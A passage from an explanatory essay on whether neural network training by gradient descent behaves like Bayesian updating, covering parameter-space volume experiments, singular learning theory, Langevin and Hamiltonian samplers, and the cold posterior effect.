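The two sets of frequencies were close. Training with squared error and sampling from the posterior both produced the same 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The probabilities of the common labellings typically agreed within a factor of ten, and a few tens of labellings made up 90% of both distributions. The average error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for the posterior. Only 166,751 of the 10³⁰ labellings have three errors or fewer, so the prior has to favour good labellings enormously for random sampling to find them.

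Mingard and colleagues found similar, though often looser, correlations in other settings. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, on pictures of clothing. They also classified film reviews with a network designed for sequences, and radar measurements of the upper atmosphere with a smaller network. Four variants of SGD gave broadly similar results. On MNIST, the correlation became tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

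The match is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ suggests. In the same experiments, errors on different images were roughly independent, so the error rates on individual images roughly determine the probability of a labelling. Two learners that tend to misclassify the same few images will therefore produce the same labellings with similar probabilities. The result amounts to agreement on about a hundred error rates, most of which must be near zero because the average is below 2%. The test set could not be much larger, because doubling it roughly squares the number of runs required.

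Mingard and colleagues also found differences between optimisers, which they call second-order effects. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, average error rose from 1.13% for batches of 32 images to 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.14%. These differences are small compared with the 50% error of a random labelling, but more than halving the error rate is a large improvement for someone who wants an accurate classifier.

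The correlation weakened when the data were less regular. After replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones, Mingard and colleagues measured an error of 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for training. The labellings that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training therefore found almost all the functions that were probable under the posterior, along with many improbable ones.

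They explain this using basins of attraction. A function's basin is the set of starting points from which training ends at that function. If volumes differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, a function with a vastly larger volume will probably have a larger basin too, whatever the details of the optimiser. If the differences are modest, those details can determine which function training reaches. The explanation is heuristic, and it leaves open whether SGD reaches the favoured functions on harder problems. It also applies only to single functions. A simple function can have a larger volume than any other function but a smaller volume than an immense number of complicated ones combined. This distinction also matters when people count the goals a trained AI might have.

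### Finding networks without gradients

Another way to test the argument is to find networks that fit the data without using gradients and see whether they generalise. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks with several such methods. The simplest, guess and check, draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. Chiang and colleagues found that, with very few training examples, these networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained by SGD, which suggested that the choice of optimiser was secondary.

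Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between SGD and guess and check to poor starting weights. They collected 2,000 networks trained by SGD and 2,000 found by guess and check, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With each starting weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. Weights that large produce extreme outputs, so the loss is tiny once the training images are classified correctly, and SGD then nearly stops changing the weights. With standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a whole layer does not change how these networks classify images.

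So among networks that fit 16 examples, those that SGD finds are much better than average. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network improved SGD and had little effect on guess and check, while adding layers made both worse. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture.

Guess and check quickly becomes impossible with more data. A random yes-or-no function has a one in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32 labels, and a random choice among ten classes has a 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ chance of fitting 600. Pakman and colleagues instead estimated volumes with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It walks randomly through the weights, changing a few at a time, and calculates training and test accuracy after each change. Every visit to a pair of accuracies raises the estimated volume for that pair, and the walk accepts moves to pairs with high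 estimates less often. Eventually it visits all pairs about equally often, and the accumulated estimates give the logarithm of each volume up to a constant. To make this feasible, they restricted every weight to +1 or −1, but some estimates still took more than 600 hours.

The table gives test accuracy for the base model, a network with about 76,000 weights that sorts images into ten classes. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training set.

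| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, SGD | Clothing, random | Clothing, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |

SGD's advantage fell from about 26 points at 30 images to about 8 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and found that, in many models, the typical fitting network did at least as well as networks trained with SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) had reported a similar result for a small network that learned to separate points on spirals, where the parameter settings that filled most of the zero-error region had very high test accuracy.

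Data could have this effect because each new example eliminates the parameter settings that get it wrong. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), this changes which solutions fill a large volume of parameter space. A poor solution can account for most of the settings that fit 30 examples but none of those that fit 600.

Whether the gap closes completely is less clear. SGD's advantage shrank between 30 and 300 images in all six combinations of three architectures and two data sets. Between 300 and 600 images, it shrank in three and grew slightly in the other three, and it was still 7 to 12 points at 600. Mingard and colleagues found no such advantage with 10,000 images, which fits the trend, but their figure for random networks came from a Gaussian process and their task had only two classes. Nobody has measured the volumes for a network as large as the ones companies deploy.

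### The learning coefficient

Measuring the volume of parameter settings that classify every example correctly works when a network outputs labels. If it outputs probabilities or quantities, the settings that fit best may have no volume, just as a line has no area. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles this case by measuring how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the required fit gets closer.

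The theory is named after models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the function. Neither does doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights, if the unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can have any value. The loss is therefore flat in some directions, which is why the classical formulas fail.

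Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, define the local version of the learning coefficient. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of the settings near a best setting whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction, and c is a constant. In a classical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Flat directions lower it.

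A model with two weights, each between −1 and 1, shows what the coefficient measures.

| Loss | Share of settings with loss below 0.0001 | Share below 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 |
| w₁² | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 5.6% | 0.8% | 1/2 |

Only one point minimises the loss in the first row, and making the tolerance a hundred times stricter divides the volume by a hundred. In the second row w₂ has no effect, so the same change divides the volume by only ten. The loss in the third row involves a product of weights, like the model in which gradient descent and Bayesian updating gave different results. This loss is zero along both axes, and the volume shrinks even more slowly because m is 2.

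λ has an advantage over the curvature of the loss, a more familiar measure of flatness, because it does not depend on how the model is parameterised. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next changes the curvature but not the function or λ.

The coefficient enters the posterior through the free energy of a region of parameter space, which is minus the logarithm of the region's marginal likelihood. For a large number of examples n it is approximately

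F = nL + λ log n

where L is the average training loss at the best setting in the region. The second term is a version of MacKay's Occam factor. After n examples, settings whose average loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum have lost most of their probability. The volume that remains is proportional to about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. The coin of unknown bias has one ordinary parameter, so λ is 1/2. After nine heads in ten tosses the formula gives 3.25 + 1.15 = 4.40, not far from the exact value of 4.70.

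The difference in F between two regions is the logarithm of the posterior odds between them. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5 and an average loss 0.01 nats above the minimum, and a complicated one has λ = 50 and no excess loss. After 10,000 examples, the simple solution's excess loss adds 100 nats to its F, but its lower λ reduces F by 45 × ln 10,000, or 414 nats, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours it. The two solutions have equal F when 0.01n = 45 ln n, at about n = 48,600. The next 1,000 examples multiply the odds in favour of the complicated solution by almost 9,000. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch abruptly from one solution to another just because it has seen more data of the same kind.

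The favoured solution may still predict poorly from limited data. The theory also covers a table with a separate adjustable probability for every possible input, where learning one entry doesn't help predict the others. A Bayesian with this architecture and prior would favour a solution with a low coefficient, but whether such solutions suit the problem depends on the architecture.

### Measuring the coefficient in trained networks

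Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ around the current weights instead. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, explain how to define a local posterior for this, using a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights to keep samples nearby. Noisy gradient steps produce the samples. The more the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, the higher the estimate of λ.

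Cullen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Jesse Hoogland and others tracked the coefficient as small language models trained, and found that changes in its curve corresponded to the appearance of new linguistic abilities. Cullen and colleagues study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new cases for a long time, and then improves suddenly as training continues. They trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 53, so that 50 + 10 gives 7. Each of the network's 1,024 hidden units squares its input.

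The estimated coefficient, averaged over 100 runs, rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Accuracy on the training sums hardly changed during the same period, and the estimate used only training data. An estimate of the curvature followed the same pattern until the network had mastered the task, but then rose while the coefficient kept falling, so the two measure different things. Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a region of memorising solutions with a high coefficient to a region of generalising solutions with a lower one.

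The measured curves support that account better than the paper's formulas do. For p possible numbers and K hidden units, the formulas give a coefficient of at most pK/2 for a memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalising one, which is nearly three times as high. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the memorising one was calculated with the first layer held fixed. Cullen and colleagues also note that the generalising figure would be lower if several hidden units did the same job. Even so, the formulas alone do not establish that the generalising region has the lower coefficient.

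Grokking also complicates the comparison with Bayesian updating. The free energy changes with the number of examples, which is fixed in these experiments. If the posterior gives more probability to the generalising region at the end of training, it did so just as much during the long period when the network was memorising. The delay must therefore come from SGD's search, and a network stopped during the delay would be a very atypical draw from the posterior. Cullen and colleagues accept that their analysis identifies the favoured region but does not describe how SGD moves.

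Local posteriors can be useful even without assuming that training samples from the global one. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on random 16-by-16 grids, each with a connected path of occupied squares from bottom to top. They measured how the local posterior would respond to a change in the density of occupied squares, and predicted that the model would learn about the paths more easily from sparser grids. When they retrained the model, it did learn to produce such paths faster from data weighted towards sparse grids, and more slowly from data weighted towards dense ones.

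### Neural networks and Solomonoff induction

The preference for functions with many equivalent parameter settings resembles Solomonoff induction, an older theory of ideal prediction that uses Bayesian updating over all computer programs. Even if the prior is uniform over programs of some great length, short programs have an advantage, because the bits after the part that matters can be arbitrary. A program that needs 20 bits gets at least about 2⁻²⁰ of the prior, by the same counting as for network parameters. The method is impossible to compute, but its expected total log loss exceeds that of the true process by at most the number of bits in the shortest program for that process, whatever inputs arrive and in whatever order.

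Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a similar guarantee for a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are the parameter settings of a neural network, with a uniform prior over a bounded region. Choose any setting w* and tolerance ε. Let C be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of settings whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. Then over N predictions, in bits,

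total expected loss of the learner ≤ total expected loss of w* + C + Nε

The proof is the same as for a forecaster with many advisers, except that the starting weight is 2^(−C), the share of settings that nearly match w*. If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 2,000 bits more than w* over a million predictions.

This is relevant to unfamiliar cases because, unlike singular learning theory, it does not require new inputs to come from the same source as old ones. In exchange, C is stricter than the volume that defines the learning coefficient. C counts only settings that agree with w* on every input that might occur, whereas the usual theory requires only a small average loss on the training distribution. A classifier of outdoor photographs might have many settings that do equally well on those photographs but few that also agree with w* on indoor ones.

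The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. In the numerical example, a learner could match w* throughout training and then, after the inputs change, do no better than guessing on up to 2,000 yes-or-no questions that w* answers perfectly. The derivation also assumes that the learner updates on the correct answer after every prediction, so it does not cover predictions a network makes after its weights are frozen.

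Bushnaq says the comparison with Solomonoff induction still needs two results. The first is that programs can imitate a network using a modest number of extra bits, which he expects to be true in some form because a computer can simulate any network. The second is that a network's prior gives every efficient program nearly as much probability as a prior over programs would. He thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. A family of polynomials also has a parameter-function map, and there is little reason to expect its prior to resemble one over programs. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate a computer with limited time and memory, but Bushnaq could not prove the second result even for them. The obstacle is that unused parameters must not disturb the computation, whatever their values, and ensuring this takes more parameters. The size of C for real networks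 is also unknown.

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry debate an earlier sketch of Bushnaq's idea. The critics mainly object that it describes Bayesian learning and not SGD. Their example is a task where the answer depends on whether an odd number of inputs in some hidden subset are on. The rule is short, and a person could find the subset with simple algebra, but networks struggle to learn the rule by small steps.

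Kaarel also doubts that the Bayesian version generalises as well as the comparison implies. By his rough calculations, which he warns may be wrong, an infinitely wide network learning yes-or-no functions behaves more like polynomial fitting than like a search for short programs. He suggests that such a network does badly because it cannot learn intermediate quantities and build on them. If he is right, this limits what the million training runs can show. Mingard and colleagues used the infinitely wide network to estimate the posterior, so the close match they found on handwritten digits would be a match with a fairly crude kind of simplicity, and would be little evidence on whether larger networks, which do learn intermediate quantities, favour short programs.

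## Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

The volume argument is about where many separate training runs end, but another argument for a Bayesian reading of training is about the random movement within a single run. When SGD estimates a coin's bias from one random toss at a time, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.9. The weights of a network might fluctuate in a similar way. If the run spent time at each setting of the weights in proportion to that setting's posterior probability, stopping it at a random moment would give a sample from the posterior.

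### Gradient steps with added noise

Physicists use Langevin dynamics to describe a particle that slides downhill while random collisions jostle it, and statisticians use the same equation to sample from posteriors. Let U(θ) be minus the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, so that probable settings have low U. Each step moves the weights down the slope of U and adds noise:

new θ = θ − (h/2) × (slope of U at θ) + √h × ξ

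Here h is a small step size, and ξ is a fresh standard normal draw for each weight, so the noise is equally strong in all directions (isotropic).

In a large collection of such particles with density p(θ), the slope produces a flow proportional to −U′p. The noise moves particles from denser regions to sparser ones, which produces a flow proportional to −p′. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel everywhere, which requires p′ = −U′p. The solution is p proportional to exp(−U), which is the posterior. The argument works for any smooth U, although a particle may take an extremely long time to cross from one valley to another.

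Langevin steps sample accurately from the posterior only if the step size h is small. For example, after ten measurements of a fixed quantity, with a prior and measurement noise that both have variance 1, the posterior variance is 1/11, or 0.091. Langevin steps with h = 0.01 settle at a variance of 0.093, but with h = 0.1 they settle at 0.125.

The noise also has to be the right size. Multiplying its variance by a temperature T changes the final distribution to one proportional to exp(−U/T). This is the posterior when T = 1, and at T = 0 the noise disappears, leaving gradient descent. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) show in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* that a broad family of samplers becomes a version of gradient descent at T = 0.

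In 2011, Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed a method for large data sets that calculates the gradient from random batches and adds noise to each step. The added noise has variance h, the step size, while the random choice of batch contributes variance proportional to h², so the added noise dominates when h is small enough. Ordinary SGD adds no noise beyond that from the batches, so it can sample from the posterior only if the batch noise has the same effect.

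### The learning rate that best matches the posterior

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples from the posterior. They assume that the batch noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance everywhere SGD goes, that the steps are small enough to treat the motion as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic with a single minimum. Under these assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a jostled particle on a spring. Its long-run distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum.

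For a single weight, let a be the curvature of the average loss, c the variance of the gradient across examples, S the batch size, N the number of examples and ε the learning rate. The two variances to compare are

SGD: εc/(2Sa)  posterior: 1/(Na)

They are equal when ε = 2S/(Nc). In the earlier example, where SGD estimated a quantity from one measurement at a time, a, c and S were all 1. A step of 0.1 produced fluctuations with a variance of about 0.05, which is the posterior variance for 20 measurements if we ignore the prior. For 1,000 measurements, the matching step would be 0.002. Someone who chooses a step for speed or accuracy has no reason to choose the one that matches the posterior.

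With many weights, one learning rate usually cannot match the posterior in every direction. The learning rate that minimizes the KL divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior is given by the same formula, with c replaced by its average over directions. In the simplest case, where the curvature and the noise have the same main directions, SGD's variance along each one at this learning rate is the posterior variance multiplied by that direction's c and divided by the average c. For example, if there are two directions and the noise variance is nine times as large in one as in the other, SGD's variance is 1.8 times the posterior variance in the noisier direction and one fifth of it in the other.

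Multiplying each gradient by a suitable multiple of the inverse noise covariance removes the mismatch, and under the four assumptions SGD then samples from the exact posterior. Mandt and colleagues call this impractical for many real problems because the matrix is so large. They show how to tune SGD to sample approximately from the posterior with little computation, and illustrate this with linear and logistic regression. Their result gives no reason to expect ordinary training to meet the conditions.

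### Why the conditions fail in large networks

In networks, the strength of the noise depends on direction. Analyses of SGD, including Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* (2025), often assume that the noise covariance is proportional to the curvature of the loss. Under this assumption, the curvature cancels out of SGD's variance, which is then the same in every direction. The posterior, however, is wider in flatter directions, with a standard deviation ten times larger where the curvature is a hundred times lower.

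The noise also depends on the current weights, because it comes from differences between the examples' gradients. When a network fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so SGD stops moving whichever batch it draws. It stays at the first perfect solution it reaches and never visits the others. In the model with two weights and one observation, there was no batch noise, and all the variation between runs came from the starting weights.

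The loss is flat along many directions rather than bowl-shaped, and where a = 0 the formula 1/(Na) has no finite value. The posterior near such a minimum isn't Gaussian, and its shape depends on the learning coefficient.

Even where the assumptions hold, training may stop before SGD reaches its long-run distribution. Mandt and colleagues describe an early search phase, in which the assumptions often fail, then a fairly direct descent towards a minimum, and finally a phase in which SGD samples from that distribution. They also argue that no sampler based on random batches can produce more than one useful sample per pass through the data. Developers typically train language models on each piece of text at most once, and usually lower the learning rate during training, which shrinks any remaining fluctuations.

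### Slow diffusion through a porous landscape

Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory allows for flat directions. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material. In ordinary diffusion, distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time, so a particle gets ten times as far in a hundred times as long. The weights of trained networks moved more slowly. For a small language model trained on children's stories, distance grew as time to the power 0.33, so a hundredfold increase in time took the weights less than five times as far. For ResNet18, an image classifier, the exponent was 0.004, so the weights had almost stopped.

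In the theory, this exponent equals d/2λ, where λ is the learning coefficient and d, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly the process reaches new settings. A region can contain a large volume of good settings that SGD rarely reaches because the passages to them are narrow.

In a region where the strength of diffusion, D, is roughly constant, the predicted steady state is

p(w) proportional to exp(−L(w)/D)

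where L is the average training loss. The likelihood of m examples is exp(−mL(w)), so this distribution is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(mD). In other words, it is a tempered posterior with a flat prior. Since D depends on λ and d, the temperature differs between regions according to how easily SGD moves through them.

To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker used SGD to train many copies of a small network on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes of points. They also sampled from the posterior with Welling and Teh's method, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared how often each method ended in each cluster. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After they corrected for temperature, the two distributions were nearly identical, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But the correction depends on a length scale that they chose by checking how well the theory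 matched SGD's observed distribution, so some of the agreement comes from fitting.

The experiments with larger models measured how fast the weights move, but did not test whether they follow a posterior. They also calculated d from λ and the measured exponent. The prediction that d is never larger than λ therefore means only that the weights move no faster than in ordinary diffusion (an exponent of at most one half).

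Another weakness of the derivation is that it treats the noise as equally strong in all directions. The supporting proof shows that differences between directions become small as the learning rate falls or the batches grow. But the noise shrinks at the same rate, so the relative differences remain, and these distort the distribution in the quadratic case.

The theory also assumes plain SGD, large batches, a low learning rate and the existence of a steady state. Hennick and De Baerdemacker qualify their claim about the steady state with "if it exists" in their ICLR 2026 abstract. They suggest that their result explains why Mingard and colleagues found such similar frequencies for SGD and the posterior. That seems doubtful, because those training runs stopped as soon as the network fitted its data, before late-stage diffusion could reach a steady state.

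### Moving along the set of perfect solutions

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, August 2026) describes mathematically what isotropic noise would do among solutions that fit equally well. It considers a particle that starts where the loss is zero and follows Langevin dynamics with a very strong pull towards low loss. The particle can then move only along the set of zero-loss settings.

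The loss (w₁w₂)² is zero along both axes. A particle on the w₁ axis is in a valley whose width is proportional to 1/|w₁|, so the valley widens towards the origin. Random sideways motion is freer where the valley is wider, and this produces an average drift of strength 1/|w₁| towards the origin. The drift grows without limit as the particle approaches the origin, and the particle gets trapped there. If the loss is w₁⁴w₂², a particle that starts on the w₁ axis, where the learning coefficient λ is 1/2, drifts until it meets the w₂ axis, where λ is 1/4, and then stays on that axis.

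Larsson's general result suggests that the motion passes through regions of successively lower λ (or, where λ is equal, higher multiplicity m) and ends in the lowest-λ region it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set. Bayesian updating also shifts probability towards regions of low λ as data accumulate, but it does so across all regions, including those that cannot be reached from the starting point along a path of zero loss.

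The result identifies the limiting motion within each region but does not prove that the process converges to it, or that the motions in different regions join into a single path. It requires a loss function smooth enough to have a convergent power series everywhere, which excludes networks whose units output zero for every negative input. It also does not cover noise proportional to the curvature. Such noise would not move a particle on the w₁ axis along that axis, because the loss has no curvature in that direction. The mechanism therefore applies more clearly to Langevin sampling than to SGD.

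### Does a more accurate posterior predict better?

If training works because it approximates Bayesian updating, a closer approximation to the posterior should predict at least as well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that it predicted worse. They used Langevin dynamics with momentum to sample weights for two networks, one that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and one that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and averaged each network's predictions over the sampled weights.

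At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD, which classified 92.2% of the photographs correctly. They were much better below T = 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 they beat the single network's. For film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. They also found that earlier work had often used low temperatures, sometimes by mistake, and knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

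A cold posterior is computed as if there were more data. With a uniform prior, nine heads and one tail give a posterior for the coin's bias with a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10. At T = 0.1, the posterior is the same as for 90 heads and 10 tails, with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.03. As T approaches zero, only the most probable settings remain. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes this limit as a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Cooling therefore moves the sampler away from Bayes' rule and towards ordinary training.

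Wenzel and colleagues tried to rule out errors in their sampler. They tested small networks on artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 must be best on average, and it was. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect in the two main experiments. They then examined the prior, which gave every weight an independent standard normal distribution. A typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all photographs to the same few classes, which is not a sensible belief about photographs. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect either.

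### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a more accurate sampler that requires far more computation. HMC gives a particle a random push and simulates its frictionless slide across the surface U, calculating every slope from the full data set. It then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation, so in the long run it samples from the exact posterior.

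For CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains (separate sequences of samples) on 512 specialised processors and kept 720 samples in total. This took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. The table gives their results at T = 1.

| | HMC | One SGD network | Average of 50 SGD networks | Langevin sampling with batches |
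|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 89.6% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 70.9% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Same answer as HMC on ordinary photographs | 94.0% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |

The 94.0% is the agreement between one HMC chain and the other two. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate posterior did predict better. But much of its lead over a single network comes from averaging, since 50 averaged SGD networks were only about one point behind. On film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures tested, so there was no cold posterior effect.

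All these methods used a fixed set of 40,960 photographs without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding shifted and mirrored copies during training. Wenzel and colleagues trained their SGD network with augmentation, and it reached 92.2% accuracy, higher than any method in the table. The two experiments used somewhat different networks, but the comparison is still a reason not to conclude that exact Bayesian updating beats SGD as people normally use it.

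The corrupted photographs are more informative about unfamiliar cases. They come from CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 16 kinds of damage at various intensities. On these photographs, HMC was no better than a single SGD network and much worse than the average of 50. The model with two weights illustrates a possible reason. The observation left the difference between the weights unconstrained, so the difference varies as much across posterior samples as it does under the prior, whereas training with weight decay shrinks it to zero. Corruption may likewise produce inputs for which a network's output depends on weights the training data left unconstrained. Networks drawn from the posterior would respond to these inputs at random, while networks trained by SGD would hardly respond. Lowering the temperature reduces this leftover variation, and Izmailov and colleagues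 found that it made HMC's predictions much more robust.

Similar answers from SGD and the posterior on ordinary test cases are therefore not enough to predict how a trained network will behave when the inputs change.

### Explanations for the cold posterior effect

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with augmentation turned off, the effect on photographs disappeared. Some cooling may be justified when augmentation is used, because a mirrored photograph of a cat is further evidence about what cats look like, which the likelihood does not count. But augmentation cannot explain the effect on film reviews, because that experiment used none. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) also cites a 2022 study by Seth Nabarro and others in which the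 effect persisted after they had properly built augmentation into the Bayesian model.

Carefully selected labels could have a similar effect. Suppose a photograph enters a data set only if ten people independently give it the same label. The probability of ten such labels is the tenth power of the probability of one, so a likelihood that counts the label once uses only about a tenth of the evidence. In a related argument, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) say in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that common priors greatly overestimate how random the labels are in clean data sets such as CIFAR-10, where asking someone to label the same photographs again would yield little new information. A cold posterior may then express people's real beliefs better than the standard posterior does. For regression with a Gaussian process, they note, every positive temperature corresponds to an exact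 posterior under some modified prior, but no such direct equivalence exists for classification.

The evidence on priors is mixed. Cheng and colleagues describe experiments by Vincent Fortuin and others in which priors that allow occasional large weights improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues tested three differently shaped priors on film reviews and got almost the same accuracy with each, between 86.3% and 86.9%. They conclude that a network's architecture affects the prior over functions more than the distribution of its weights does.

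Several of these explanations are forms of misspecification, but misspecification does not by itself imply that colder is better. The statistician Peter Grünwald has argued for tempering in the opposite direction. His SafeBayes method raises the likelihood to a power below one, which corresponds to T above 1, so that the posterior concentrates more slowly when the model is wrong. Suppose a file of coin tosses accidentally lists every toss twice. An analyst who treats the entries as independent will count the evidence twice and be overconfident, and taking the square root of the likelihood corrects the error exactly. The model in the example of the ten labellers has the opposite problem, because it undercounts the evidence. Someone who attributes the cold posterior effect to misspecification therefore has to say what is wrong with the model.

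Temperature may also matter less as data accumulate. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that tempering has no influence on predictions under several conditions, including a large sample. After 900 heads and 100 tails, for example, the forecasts at T = 1 and T = 0.1 differ by less than 0.001. A network with more weights than training examples may be far from the large-sample case.

### Did the chains cover the posterior?

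All these explanations assume that the samples came from the right distribution. Bushnaq disputes this for HMC in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. Izmailov and colleagues had checked their chains with a standard statistic, R̂, which compares the variation across all the chains with the variation within a single chain. A value near 1 means the two are about equal. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. It was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over the weights.

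Bushnaq argues that matching the posterior's predictions isn't enough to show that gradient descent samples from it, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. A chain that moved quickly between valleys in the loss, without staying longer in the bigger ones that belong to simpler functions, would spend too much of its time in small valleys, where he expects solutions to generalise poorly.

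The large R̂ values do not establish that HMC failed to find the posterior. Two chains can order a layer's units differently and disagree about individual weights, yet still represent the same distribution over functions. But three chains can also agree about predictions because they have all missed the same large region. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such a region could contain most of the posterior probability without any test revealing it. There is therefore still real doubt about whether HMC found the posterior.

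Bushnaq's reason for suspecting an error is weaker. He says that HMC generalised worse than SGD, and that this should be impossible because nothing beats Bayesian updating. But on ordinary test photographs HMC was six points better than a single SGD network, as his view predicts, and it lost its advantage only on corrupted photographs. Moreover, Bayesian updating is guaranteed to be best only on average over problems drawn from the prior, so a poor result on real photographs could mean that the prior was bad rather than that the sampler failed.

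### Samplers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work attributes more of the cold posterior effect to the method used to approximate the posterior. Cheng and colleagues compared seven methods, four priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The method mattered much more than the prior, which made little difference. The cold posterior effect was strongest for mean-field methods, which approximate the posterior by treating every weight as independent.

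The two-weight model shows how this approximation can make cooling useful. With a noisy observation at (1, 1), the true posterior variance is 2/3 for each weight and for their sum, because the weights are negatively correlated. The best approximation with independent weights gives each weight a variance of 1/2, which is too small, and their sum a variance of 1, which is too large. Cooling to T = 2/3 corrects the variance of the sum but reduces the variance of the difference from half its true value to a third. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by James Odgers and others that found the same pattern of errors in mean-field methods and showed that cooling can compensate for it.

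Methods that train a group of networks together and push them to differ from each other were much less sensitive to temperature, and they often matched or beat SGD. Cheng and colleagues did not test HMC, so their results don't settle whether the exact posterior of a large network needs cooling. But they show that a cold posterior effect found with one approximate method is weak evidence against Bayesian updating itself.

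Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) report in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that the leading methods for sampling from a neural network's posterior still handle its many separate peaks poorly, and take much longer than ordinary training even for small networks. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes one response, which is to run many chains, each starting from a different trained network. Such ensembles give some of the best available estimates of a network's uncertainty.

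Samplers that start their chains from trained networks are useful in practice but less useful as a test of SGD. If each chain stays near its starting network, the number of chains in each valley of the loss reflects how often training leads there, not how much posterior probability the valley contains. Such a sampler can measure the uncertainty around the solutions SGD finds, but it cannot show whether SGD reaches each valley in proportion to its posterior probability.

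## How search and the order of data separate training from Bayesian updating

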